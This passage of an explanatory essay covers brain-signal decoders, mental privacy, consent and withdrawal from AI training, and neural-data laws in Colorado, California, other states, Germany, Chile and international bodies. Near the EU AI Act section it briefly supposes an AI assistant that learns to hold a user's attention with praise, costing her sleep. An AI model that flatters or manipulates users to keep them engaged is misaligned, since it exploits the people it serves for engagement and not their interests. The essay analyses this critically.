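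The signal may also appear before she has made up her mind, or without her noticing. People can normally feel tempted by something and decide against it without leaving a record. If the headset picks up a moment of pleasure at the flattering reply before she clicks the critical one, the company has a record of the temptation as well as the decision.

People have some control over brain recordings. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* points out that they can ruin a recording by moving their muscles, letting their minds wander or doing a different mental task. But these tricks tend to spoil whatever else the device is recording at the time, and only someone who knows about the recording will try them.

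Ordinary behaviour can also reveal things people haven't chosen to disclose. Our eyes drift towards what interests us, and a run of purchases can reveal a pregnancy. Mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze have already made a reward model more accurate without any brain recording. Decoding silent speech may not require brain recording either. TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026) describes a company, Tacit, that is training a model to read mouth movements. If a webcam and a brain-recording headset reveal the same preference, it makes little sense to protect the user from only one of them.

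That is a good argument for protecting gaze data better, but a weak one for protecting brain data less. People learn from childhood to control their faces and hands, but few have practiced controlling their brain responses. A headset can also pick up reactions that never show in the face or hands.

### What decoders can read today

Implants reveal the most. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. All had little or no intelligible speech because of a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Three of them imagined saying sentences that the researchers gave them while a decoder turned their brain activity into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33%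 of the words wrong, depending on the person. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

These people were trying to produce text, but the researchers also tested what a decoder could pick up when nobody had asked for inner speech. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows, then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could identify the arrows from activity in a speech area better than chance, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They did no better than chance when she had only one arrow to remember, or a drawing that she could memorise as a picture. Two other participants silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoder's numbers rose as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish.

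A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech better than chance. Someone who agreed to have her attempted speech read might therefore expose her inner speech too. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* argues that mental privacy should cover not only deliberate intrusion but also this kind of accident, where a device says aloud what its user meant to keep to herself.

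Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which is possible because trying to speak changes the overall level of activity in a recognisable way. This worked well on stored recordings, but they didn't test it live. They also gave one participant a password that she had to think before decoding would start. In live tests, the system detected whether she had thought it with 98.75% accuracy. Antipov (2026), in *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши*, reports that the password was "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which people rarely think by chance.

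Antipov's December article describes a newer test of the password by a team called RuxyTrace. The team's lock blocked all 33 recordings without the password, but opened for only 35 of the 47 that contained it. Failing to open annoys the user but protects her privacy. But zero leaks in 33 tests is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 9%, which would be far too high for someone who wears an implant all day. The same team connected one volunteer's recordings to Qwen, an existing Chinese language model, and reproduced word for word 21 of 100 imagined sentences drawn from a 50-word vocabulary. In September, Myle reported in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that a Neuralink implant had turned a patient's imagined speech into sound, in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

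Scanners can also recover language without surgery. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes an fMRI experiment by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories, and the researchers trained a separate decoder for each person. The decoders usually captured the gist of new stories but missed the exact words. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet," the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet." A decoder trained on one person failed on the others, and participants could defeat their own decoder by naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The researchers saw these limits as some protection, since nobody could train a decoder for a person without that person's active cooperation.

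That protection is weaker now. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the team needed only about an hour with a new person. The person watches short silent films in the scanner, and an algorithm maps her brain activity onto that of someone who has already done the 16 hours. She still has to cooperate, and can still resist later. But someone could willingly watch cartoons for an hour without understanding that it would let researchers decode her thoughts. By consenting, the early volunteers also made it easier to decode the thoughts of other people, who had no say in the matter.

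Consumer headsets can't do anything like this. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is a better recording method that also needs no surgery. It uses a helmet-like scanner to detect the magnetic fields of active neurons. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, describes a system that works out what people are typing. Volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the text. With MEG, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that an earlier version got 32% wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The system also used the timing of each keystroke, which it wouldn't have for a private thought.

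EEG carries some information about words. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time for about 49 hours. Their decoder identified the words better than chance and kept improving as they added data. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) also found that decoding improved with more data in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, which covered 723 people.

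Inner speech is much harder to decode. Marquardt and colleagues describe an experiment with five words in which decoders identified the word a person was reading 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but did no better than chance when people imagined the words. They think the main obstacle is a lack of labels. To train a decoder of spontaneous thoughts, researchers would need to know what someone was thinking at each moment, which would already require a device that reads minds.

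So no headset maker can read the sentences in a customer's head. Products such as the headphones that White (2026) reviews in *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* use 12 EEG sensors to track focus and fatigue. But liking or disliking something is far simpler than a sentence, and weak evidence about it adds up. Suppose a decoder is right 56% of the time about whether a user likes a news post. If she consistently likes or dislikes one party's posts, reads 101 of them, and the decoder's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that most of the readings will be right about her sympathies. She could therefore reveal her politics even if she has been told that the decoder is barely better than a coin flip. The same arithmetic applies to glances and to pauses while scrolling.

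### Mental privacy, freedom of thought and "neurorights"

In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued that existing human rights might not be enough to protect people from the misuse of neurotechnology. They proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues argued that companies should share people's neural data only if those people had explicitly opted in. The legal scholar Nita Farahany built *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) around cognitive liberty, which for her includes mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination over one's own mind.

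Privacy and freedom of thought are connected because people need to be able to consider ideas they may reject. An employee who thinks her manager will see how she reacts to a union leaflet may decide not to read it. She is then less free to think about joining, even though nobody has altered her brain or punished her. The philosopher Michael Lynch wrote that if someone could read all your thoughts by telepathy, "your existence as a distinct person would begin to shrink."

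The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that campaigners should stop lobbying for neurorights, though he accepts that some uses of neurotechnology threaten human rights. He thinks that adding new rights whenever a technology appears devalues the existing ones, and that the proposals wrongly treat the brain as a special case. He would rather develop existing rights, such as freedom of thought. Some of the proposed rights are also vague. The list he criticised includes a right to free will, and it is hard to see how a judge would enforce that when philosophers can't agree on what free will is.

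Bublitz seems right that a new name adds little protection by itself. It is more useful to say which uses are wrong and why, and *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) does some of this. It separates decoding what someone is thinking or feeling now from using brain data to estimate lasting traits, such as a risk of depression. Decoding a thought without permission is wrong even if nobody uses the result, much like reading a diary. This holds even though every decoder has to interpret the signal, since a diary needs interpreting too. Estimating traits is harmful mainly because others can use the estimates to exclude people or charge them more. For decoding thoughts, Ienca suggests consent tied to a particular purpose. For estimating traits, he would rely more on independently enforced limits on what companies may do with the data. He also doubts that a single neurorights framework can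 cover both.

A neural estimate that the woman enjoyed reply B describes what she felt at that moment, but a year of such estimates forms a profile of someone who responds to praise. She could agree to each reading and still have good reason to object to the profile.

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, propose asking whether a signal carries communicative intent, meaning that the person is trying to tell someone something. Signals that drive the mouth and tongue usually do. Signals that represent meaning, which Tang's decoder relied on, occur whether a person is talking, watching a film or thinking privately.

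By this test, neural feedback raises a serious privacy concern by design. Developers want it because people produce it without trying to communicate. They could restore some intent by having the headset score only the ten seconds after the user pressed a key, but they would then lose much of the effortless data that attracted them to brain signals.

### What valid consent would need

People in very different situations might tick the same consent box: an annotator paid to rate AI replies while wearing an EEG cap, an employee whose firm hands out headsets, and someone who uses a free assistant through her own headphones.

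Each person needs to be told a purpose for the recordings that is specific enough for her to tell if it changed. This is easiest for the annotator, whose contract can say that the recordings will be used only to train a decoder to tell which of two replies people prefer. The employee may be told that the headsets are for safety, but CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that such devices can predict when people are likely to be productive and when they should take a break. A reading that could help her decide when to rest could also help her manager rank her.

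People who freely agree to have their brain signals recorded may never be told the real purpose, in which case they haven't consented to it. The Canadian company Interaxon sells the Muse headband, which gives people reports on their sleep and meditation. It trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings before its privacy policy mentioned this, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) adds that Interaxon revised the policy after journalists asked questions. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* summarises an investigation by *Science* and the Pulitzer Center, which found that several companies had initially failed to spell out this use.

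Knowing what else a recording might reveal is harder, because decoders keep improving and a company can't list inferences that aren't possible yet. Interaxon says it removed names and email addresses, but researchers warn that this may not eliminate the risk, according to Tech Times UK. Recordings can also reach people the user never dealt with. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) cites a UN report warning that data from a gaming headset could become evidence in court.

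A company could instead promise that the headset will compute only one result, such as "prefers A", send it and delete the recording. The annotator's employer could probably work this way once it had a decoder, though it would have no recordings left to train a better one. The promise would help the free user most, since months of stored recordings could otherwise be read by any future decoder. It would help the employee less, because her manager may learn from even a single fatigue score that she is ill or has a new baby.

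How freely a person can refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing. The annotator is free enough if the same firm offers ordinary rating work at similar pay. If headset work is the only work available and she needs the money for rent, her signature is weaker evidence of consent. The user on the free plan can refuse if the assistant works as well without brain data. Charging $20 a month for privacy would mainly pressure people who can't spare the money.

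The employee is in the weakest position, even if her firm calls the headset voluntary. If 19 of her 20 colleagues wear one, her manager will notice that she doesn't. An employer could reduce the pressure by having an outside body hold the recordings and never telling managers who takes part. Without such an arrangement, her consent shouldn't count for much.

All three should also be able to see what the decoder inferred and dispute it. People remember what they clicked, but they may have no idea how their brains responded, and some will accept a false account of their own preferences. Since decoders often contradict people who have firm opinions, a developer should remove a label if the person rejects it, without asking for proof. The annotator could review disagreements at the end of a session, although this would use up some of the paid time the headset was supposed to save. The free user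 could see a list of inferences, such as "prefers gentle criticism", and delete any of them. An employee who disputes a low "engagement" score has no obvious way to prove she was interested, so someone other than her manager would need the power to discard it.

### Why withdrawal is hard

The annotator, the employee and the free user can all take the headset off. Undoing what a company has already learned from them is much harder, although some kinds of data are easy to remove. If a developer keeps only the average rating m of n users, it can remove one user's rating x by calculating

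new average = (n × m − x) / (n − 1).

If a user who gave a 9 leaves a group of 1,000 whose average is 6, the new average is 5.997, the same as if she had never taken part.

A neural network doesn't store separate contributions like this. In simplified form, each step of training changes the model's weights w by

new w = w − η × g(w, x),

where x is an example, g is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on that example, and η is the size of the step. The size and direction of each step depend on the current weights. If the woman's recording is the 500th example, it slightly changes the weights from which step 501 starts, and so affects every later step. Subtracting her original step at the end wouldn't undo those later effects.

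The developer could retrain the model without her data, but retraining a large model each time someone leaves is far too expensive. It could instead split users into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs, so that it would have to retrain only one model when somebody withdrew. Each model would then learn from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback when the signal is as weak as EEG. Other methods cost less and adjust a trained model to act as if it had never seen an example, but it is hard to verify that none of the example's influence remains.

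With neural feedback, the problem extends to several models. Recordings train a decoder, the decoder labels replies, the labels train a reward model, and the reward model shapes an assistant. A developer may then use the assistant's output to train the next assistant. To remove the influence of the woman's recordings completely, the developer would have to redo every stage.

Another approach, called differential privacy, limits each person's influence in advance by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that, for any possible outcome,

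P(outcome with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without her data).

If ε is 0.1, her taking part makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Stronger guarantees need more noise, which again does the most harm when the signal is weak. The guarantee also does not stop anyone from using the finished decoder on her, if it was trained on enough other people.

A person may object to helping build a product at all, however little her recordings affect it. Eight hours of recordings are 0.016% of the 50,000 hours that Interaxon used, and the model would probably have turned out much the same without them. A company might point this out, but it only answers a worry about leaking her secrets.

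Released data are the hardest to take back. Kunz and colleagues made their recordings public so that others could check the results, which is good scientific practice. RuxyTrace used those recordings to build its new decoder without recruiting any participants of its own. If a participant changed their mind now, researchers could take down the original files but not recall every copy.

People can reasonably agree to things they can't undo, such as publishing a photograph, if they know that in advance. An honest consent form would say that the company will delete a person's recordings on request and leave them out of future training, but can't remove their effect on existing models. The company could also hold new recordings for a month before using them, so that people can change their minds before the recordings affect a model.

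### People who can't speak or move

For somebody who is paralysed and can't speak, these risks may be worth taking. Sankaran and Chiong report that existing communication aids usually allow fewer than 15 words a minute, compared with 150 to 200 in fluent speech. In one trial, an implant let a patient with severe vocal paralysis produce 78 words a minute. At 15 words a minute, it is hard to argue with a doctor or join a conversation before the subject changes. Kunz and colleagues found that participants who used inner speech to produce text preferred it to attempting to speak, partly because it was less tiring.

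Protecting privacy by limiting decoders to signals that drive the mouth and tongue would exclude some of the people who most need help. Certain strokes and some forms of ALS damage the neurons that produce those signals. These patients may need a decoder that works from meaning, despite its greater privacy risk, so Sankaran and Chiong oppose banning such decoders. They want researchers to involve prospective users in deciding how to balance speed against certainty that a message was intended, in keeping with the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us without us."

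Decoding someone's words is also different from guessing her wants. A speech implant lets her say what she wants, and she can qualify it, joke about it, lie or change her mind. What she says is a stated preference and deserves the same weight as anyone else's. A system that infers her preference from her brain activity while carers show her two meals takes that control away. If she can use a speech implant or an eye tracker, carers should ask her. Reading her reactions is easier to justify when she can't produce any deliberate signal.

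People who can't speak may still be able to consent. One of Kunz and colleagues' participants could voluntarily move only his eyes, and he used them to communicate. Consent is harder to establish when the decoder is a person's only way to communicate, because carers would have to use it to ask whether they may use it. They could first test it on questions with known answers, such as the names of the person's children. They could then ask both "Do you want to go on?" and "Do you want to stop?", since a decoder biased towards "yes" would answer "yes" to both. People with a progressive disease can also say in advance what they would accept later. If someone later seems to refuse, that should normally outweigh their earlier agreement, because people's wishes often change as they live with a disability.

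Not reading her brain also has a drawback, because somebody will still decide what she eats, who visits her and how much pain relief she gets, and without evidence from her they will have to guess what she wants.

But a woman who needs an implant to speak is also easier to exploit, because she can hardly walk away from its maker the way the free user can delete an assistant. Sankaran and Chiong note that few people have severe speech disorders, so companies may look for other ways to recover the enormous cost of development, and brain recordings are an obvious one. Ienca adds that signals from a speech implant could reveal how her disease is progressing without anyone decoding a sentence. If the maker asks her to share such data in return for keeping the implant working, her agreement means very little. Her consent would be meaningful only if the maker kept her voice working on the same terms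 even if she refused.

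## What do neural-data laws allow?

Neural-data laws mostly allow a company to read its customers' reactions from their brains if the customers agree first. In California, the company only has to tell them. The laws also limit how companies reuse recordings and require them to delete recordings on request, but few have rules on how accurate a decoder must be.

Suppose a company sells a headband that records brain signals (EEG) and sends them to the company's servers. A decoder there turns the signals into scores such as "prefers B", which are used to adapt an AI assistant to that user. The company also wants to train its next model on all users' recordings. It sells to ordinary customers in Colorado, California, Germany and Chile, and is big enough for each place's law to apply.

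### Colorado: consent, with a possible gap

Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data, HB 24-1058. It took effect on 7 August 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*. The law added neural data to the "sensitive data" that the Colorado Privacy Act already protected. Companies need opt-in consent to collect and use it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025), so a customer must actively agree before a headband records their neural data.

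Colorado defines neural data as information from measuring the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body). But it protects neural data as a type of "biological data", which includes only data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification purposes. The headband doesn't need brain activity to identify its user, because she has already logged in, so its maker could argue that her recordings aren't sensitive data. If that argument succeeded, the recordings would be ordinary personal data, which companies can collect without opt-in consent. A court might reject the argument, since legislators plainly meant to protect brain data, and a cautious company would ask for consent anyway.

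The company needs new consent to reuse the recordings in training unless the new purpose is reasonably necessary to, or compatible with, the purposes it originally gave. Improving the same headband would probably meet that test, but supplying the recordings to another company's chatbot probably wouldn't. The company must delete the personal data it holds about the user if she asks, but the Act doesn't mention models already trained on that data.

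### California: notice and a limited right to object

California's SB 1223, which took effect on 1 January 2025, defines neural data as measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything "inferred from nonneural information" (quoted in Spivack and Victory, *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, 2025). The extra protection applies only when a company collects such data to infer characteristics about someone, as the headband does.

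The company must tell the user what it collects and why, but it doesn't need her consent. She can opt out, but according to Arnold & Porter, only from uses beyond providing what she asked for. Since she bought a headband that reads her brain responses, she can't use this right to stop it from reading them.

The opt-out also doesn't apply when a company uses sensitive data to improve its own service or device. So the company could train its next decoder on her recordings without offering her a choice, as long as the use is proportionate to the purposes it disclosed. If it wanted to sell the recordings to an AI developer, she could opt out of the sale.

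In 2026 the California legislature tried to go further with AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, including neural data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026), calling its "categorical ban" "a step too far" (Law360, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). Farahany told CalMatters that a ban on sales could determine the business model of small neurotechnology companies, but would make no difference to a giant such as Meta if it kept the data for its own advertising.

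Newsom did sign SB 923, which strengthens the right to deletion from 1 January 2027. Until then, a business can refuse to delete information that it got from someone other than the consumer, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). An AI developer that bought the woman's recordings from the headband maker can refuse to delete them today, but from January it will have to delete them if she asks. The change may also cover the decoder's scores, which are information about her that she never supplied.

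Deletion could even extend to a trained model, because a 2024 amendment, AB 1008, makes clear that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. The amendment would cover a model that could reproduce her profile, but probably not a decoder that her recordings had only slightly changed.

### California's ban on brain monitoring at work

The employee whose firm hands out headsets was in a weak position to refuse. California has now addressed her case with a ban, AB 1883, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text. It forbids employers to use a surveillance tool with AI to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional state, and it has no exception for employees who agree. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed the year before.

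Emotiv, which makes EEG earbuds, told CalMatters that the software company SAP had used its technology to personalise training and that Dell had used brain data to schedule employees' breaks. Emotiv called these projects experiments. An employer that repeated them in California next year would probably break the law.

It is less clear how the ban applies to safety equipment, such as the headbands some trucking and mining companies use to detect fatigue. When the bill was still in the legislature, CalMatters wrote that it would let employers collect brain data for safety. The final text preserves employers' freedom to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but it doesn't specify whether that includes AI tools that record the brain. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee interpreted the bill more narrowly, as allowing safety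 tools only if they didn't use AI to infer certain things about workers, such as their emotional state.

The penalties are modest, at up to $500 per violation, so an employer that put headsets on 1,000 people might owe $500,000 if a court counted each person once. Earlier drafts, available in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would have let employees sue, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also exempts some aircraft, defence and space work where federal rules or contracts make monitoring reasonably necessary.

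### How six states' laws compare

Montana and Connecticut passed neural-data laws in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware followed in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes legislators as still experimenting with whether to classify neural data as health, biometric, employment or consumer data, or as something new.

| State and start date | Who must comply | Before recording | Whether inferred data counts |
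|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Companies with data on 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling data | Opt-in consent | The law doesn't mention inferences from neural data, and covers neural data only if used for identification |
| California, January 2025 | Companies with revenue above about $26.6 million, data on 100,000 residents or households, or half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Notice, with a limited opt-out | Not if inferred from non-neural information |
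| Montana, October 2025 | Possibly only companies that also handle genetic data | Express consent, often separate for each purpose and recipient | Not if it is "nonneural" information, such as pupil dilation |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Businesses that handle sensitive data, whatever their size | Opt-in consent | No explicit exclusion, but only the central nervous system counts |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Companies above a size threshold that lawmakers lowered in 2026 | Opt-in consent | Yes, if used to reveal or identify a sensitive category |
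| Vermont, January 2028 | Companies with sensitive data on 3,000 residents, among others | Opt-in consent | No explicit exclusion, but only the central nervous system counts |

The thresholds make a large difference to new companies. A start-up with 5,000 customers in each state and $2 million in revenue would fall outside Colorado's law, and outside California's too unless it earned at least half of that revenue by selling or sharing data. Connecticut's law would apply to it, and so would Vermont's from 2028. California's privacy law covers employees' data, but Colorado's doesn't.

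Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law. Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data* gives October 2025 as the law's effective date. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls the law's consent rules the most extensive of the state laws then in force. But the Future of Privacy Forum warns that the law's wording may significantly narrow which companies it covers, so these rules may not bind a company that makes only headbands.

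"Inferred data" can mean data inferred with or without a brain recording. California's and Montana's definitions of neural data exclude mental states inferred without one, for example from webcam video. Most of the definitions leave unclear whether they cover a score inferred from a brain recording, such as the headband's "prefers B". If the score isn't neural data, the company could delete the recording and keep the score under weaker rules. In California the score would still be personal information, because the state's privacy law covers inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences.

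Delaware comes closest to solving this. Governor Matt Meyer signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026 (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisories #57*, 2026). Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* describes the law's treatment of inferences as the most consequential change. Inferences from other data now count as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" something in a sensitive category. That would protect an inference that the woman is pregnant, whether it came from her shopping or her brain. It seems less likely to protect the inference that she enjoys praise, because that isn't a sensitive category. Companies will also have new duties to check the third parties to whom they disclose data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

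Vermont's S.71 addresses the reuse of recordings most directly. According to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a company needs consent, and its use of the data must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which it collected the data. The law firm thinks this would stop a company that collected brain data for a wellness service from using it to train another company's AI. The law doesn't settle whether a company may train its own AI on the data to improve the product the customer bought, though there is a credible argument that it may.

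A company could try to escape the limit by listing AI training among its purposes from the start. Cooley leaves open whether that would work. If it does, the rule will mainly affect companies that neglect to list it. Connecticut does require companies to disclose in their notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

Vermont also passed H.814, which began as a bill to create enforceable neural rights. Legislators removed those provisions. The bill now only recognises rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought, and orders a study due by 15 January 2027.

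### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law and no federal law specifically on neural data. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers recordings that hospitals and their contractors hold, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* notes that most consumer neurotechnology companies collect data outside healthcare.

That leaves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If the headband maker promised not to train AI on recordings and then did so, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. To show unfairness, it would have to prove that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. That may be hard to prove for a leaked profile of someone's reactions. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest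 frontier in data privacy*, adds that the FTC's rule on health data breaches probably applies to neural data, but that the FTC must proceed case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

The FTC can make a company delete the models it built from users' data, a remedy that the state laws mostly lack. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. A similar order would make the headband maker delete its decoder as well as the recordings, but only after the FTC had investigated and won or settled.

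The proposed Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, would direct the FTC to study how companies use neural data, find gaps in the law and recommend protections. It wouldn't directly change the rules for companies. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced it in September 2025. Revision Legal reports that Congress had enacted no bill on neural data as of 2026. If the MIND Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

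Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) argues that the Act would prevent states from passing stronger privacy rules as technology changes. EPIC campaigns for privacy and testified in favour of Delaware's bill.

### Germany: data protection and the AI Act

In Germany the company has to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies however few customers a company has. The GDPR gives the strongest protection to "special categories" of data, which include health data but not neural data. However, EEG can contain signs of epilepsy or sleep disorders, and the EU's highest court has ruled that ordinary data can fall into a special category if someone can infer a sensitive fact from it. A cautious company would therefore treat every recording as health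 data and get explicit consent before collecting it. If a regulator decided that the recordings weren't health data, the company might not need consent to tune the assistant, because it could argue that the tuning is necessary to deliver what the customer bought.

Training a general model is a separate purpose from the tuning. The company should let the customer agree to the tuning and refuse the training, because a single consent to both may not count as freely given. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. If she withdraws and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the recordings, it must erase them.

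As in Colorado, what happens to the model is less clear. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. If the woman's consent was valid when the company trained on her recordings, withdrawing it later doesn't make that training unlawful, so she probably couldn't force the company to delete the model.

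The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which is one of the few rules here that concern a decoder's reliability. A user who found "prefers flattery" in her profile could ask the company to correct it.

The EU's AI Act regulates what the headband's software does. It defines an emotion-recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which seems broad enough to include EEG. Its preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A decoder that outputs "satisfied", like the one Zhang and colleagues trained on image ratings, would probably count as emotion recognition. A company could argue that a decoder that outputs "prefers B" estimates a ranking rather than an emotion, even if it uses the same recordings and method.

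The EU AI Act bans systems it classes as emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows them but treats them as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. Companies must also tell users that the system is reading their emotions.

The Act separately bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and its preamble mentions that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. But the ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that learned to hold the woman's attention with praise might make her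 lose an hour of sleep each night, but a regulator would struggle to show that this met every condition.

### Chile: a constitutional right and one ruling

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment leaves the detailed conditions to ordinary laws, but requires those laws to protect brain activity in particular, along with the information that comes from it.

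The first test came from Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator who had bought an Emotiv headset. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) sets out the facts. Girardi chose the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept them in its cloud, and would do so even if a customer deleted the account. The privacy policy he had accepted let the company keep the recordings and share them with third parties for purposes he had never specifically approved. José Muñoz, who wrote the essay, contributed to a brief on Girardi's side.

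In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi against Emotiv. It was the first court to find that a consumer neurotechnology company had violated someone's constitutional rights by failing to protect their brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the country's health and customs authorities to examine the device. It also said that the authorities should assess such technology before companies sell it in Chile, and that using customers' recordings for research requires their express consent.

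The headband maker should therefore expect to need official clearance before selling, and each customer's separate, specific agreement before training on their recordings. It should delete those recordings when the customer leaves. But a Chilean judgment binds only the parties to the case, so another court could decide differently. A data protection law due to take effect on 1 December 2026 gives some of these duties a firmer legal basis. It requires express consent for sensitive data, gives people a right to deletion and creates an agency to enforce the rules, although it doesn't list neural data by name.

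The court protected Girardi even though he had accepted Emotiv's terms. But a California company that disclosed the same practices could have kept and used his recordings until he asked it to delete them, and could have sold them unless he opted out. A 2024 Neurorights Foundation study, reported by CalMatters, found that two-thirds of the consumer neurotechnology companies surveyed allowed themselves to share data with third parties.

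### International texts

None of the recent international texts binds a company or gives the woman a right she could enforce in court. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) explains that the Recommendation sets a shared standard and encourages countries to reform their laws, but imposes no enforceable prohibitions. Under UNESCO's constitution, governments only have to submit such a recommendation to their own competent authorities. The Recommendation stresses informed consent but warns that employees and customers may have too little power to refuse.

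The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports that the paper drew on 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms classify inferences, such as a conclusion about someone's emotions, separately from the physiological recordings they are based on. Most said they were unsure how the law classifies neurodata and how the rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together. The paper recommends that governments clarify those rules and who is responsible for the data. It also recommends common technical standards, secure sharing and international cooperation.

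Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, found it more striking that almost none of the firms reported any contact with data protection authorities, though they had dealt with medical-device regulators. Strict consent rules can achieve little if the regulator who enforces them has never spoken to the companies. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult the public on neurodata guidance in early 2027.

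The UN Secretary-General's report, A/81/351, went to the General Assembly on 15 October 2026 and focuses on the justice system. Global Issues quotes its warning against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness". The report calls for bans on coercive and abusive uses and, unusually among these texts, for scientific validation as well as consent. Both this report and the September statement by the European Group on Ethics are advice that governments can ignore.

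### Should the law regulate the source or the use?

Most of the state laws regulate neural data because of where it comes from rather than what it reveals. Suppose three companies learn that the woman prefers gentle criticism, one from a headband, one from a wristband that picks up nerve signals in her arm, and one from a webcam. Connecticut counts only the headband's data as neural data, while California also counts the wristband's. None of the six states counts the webcam's images.

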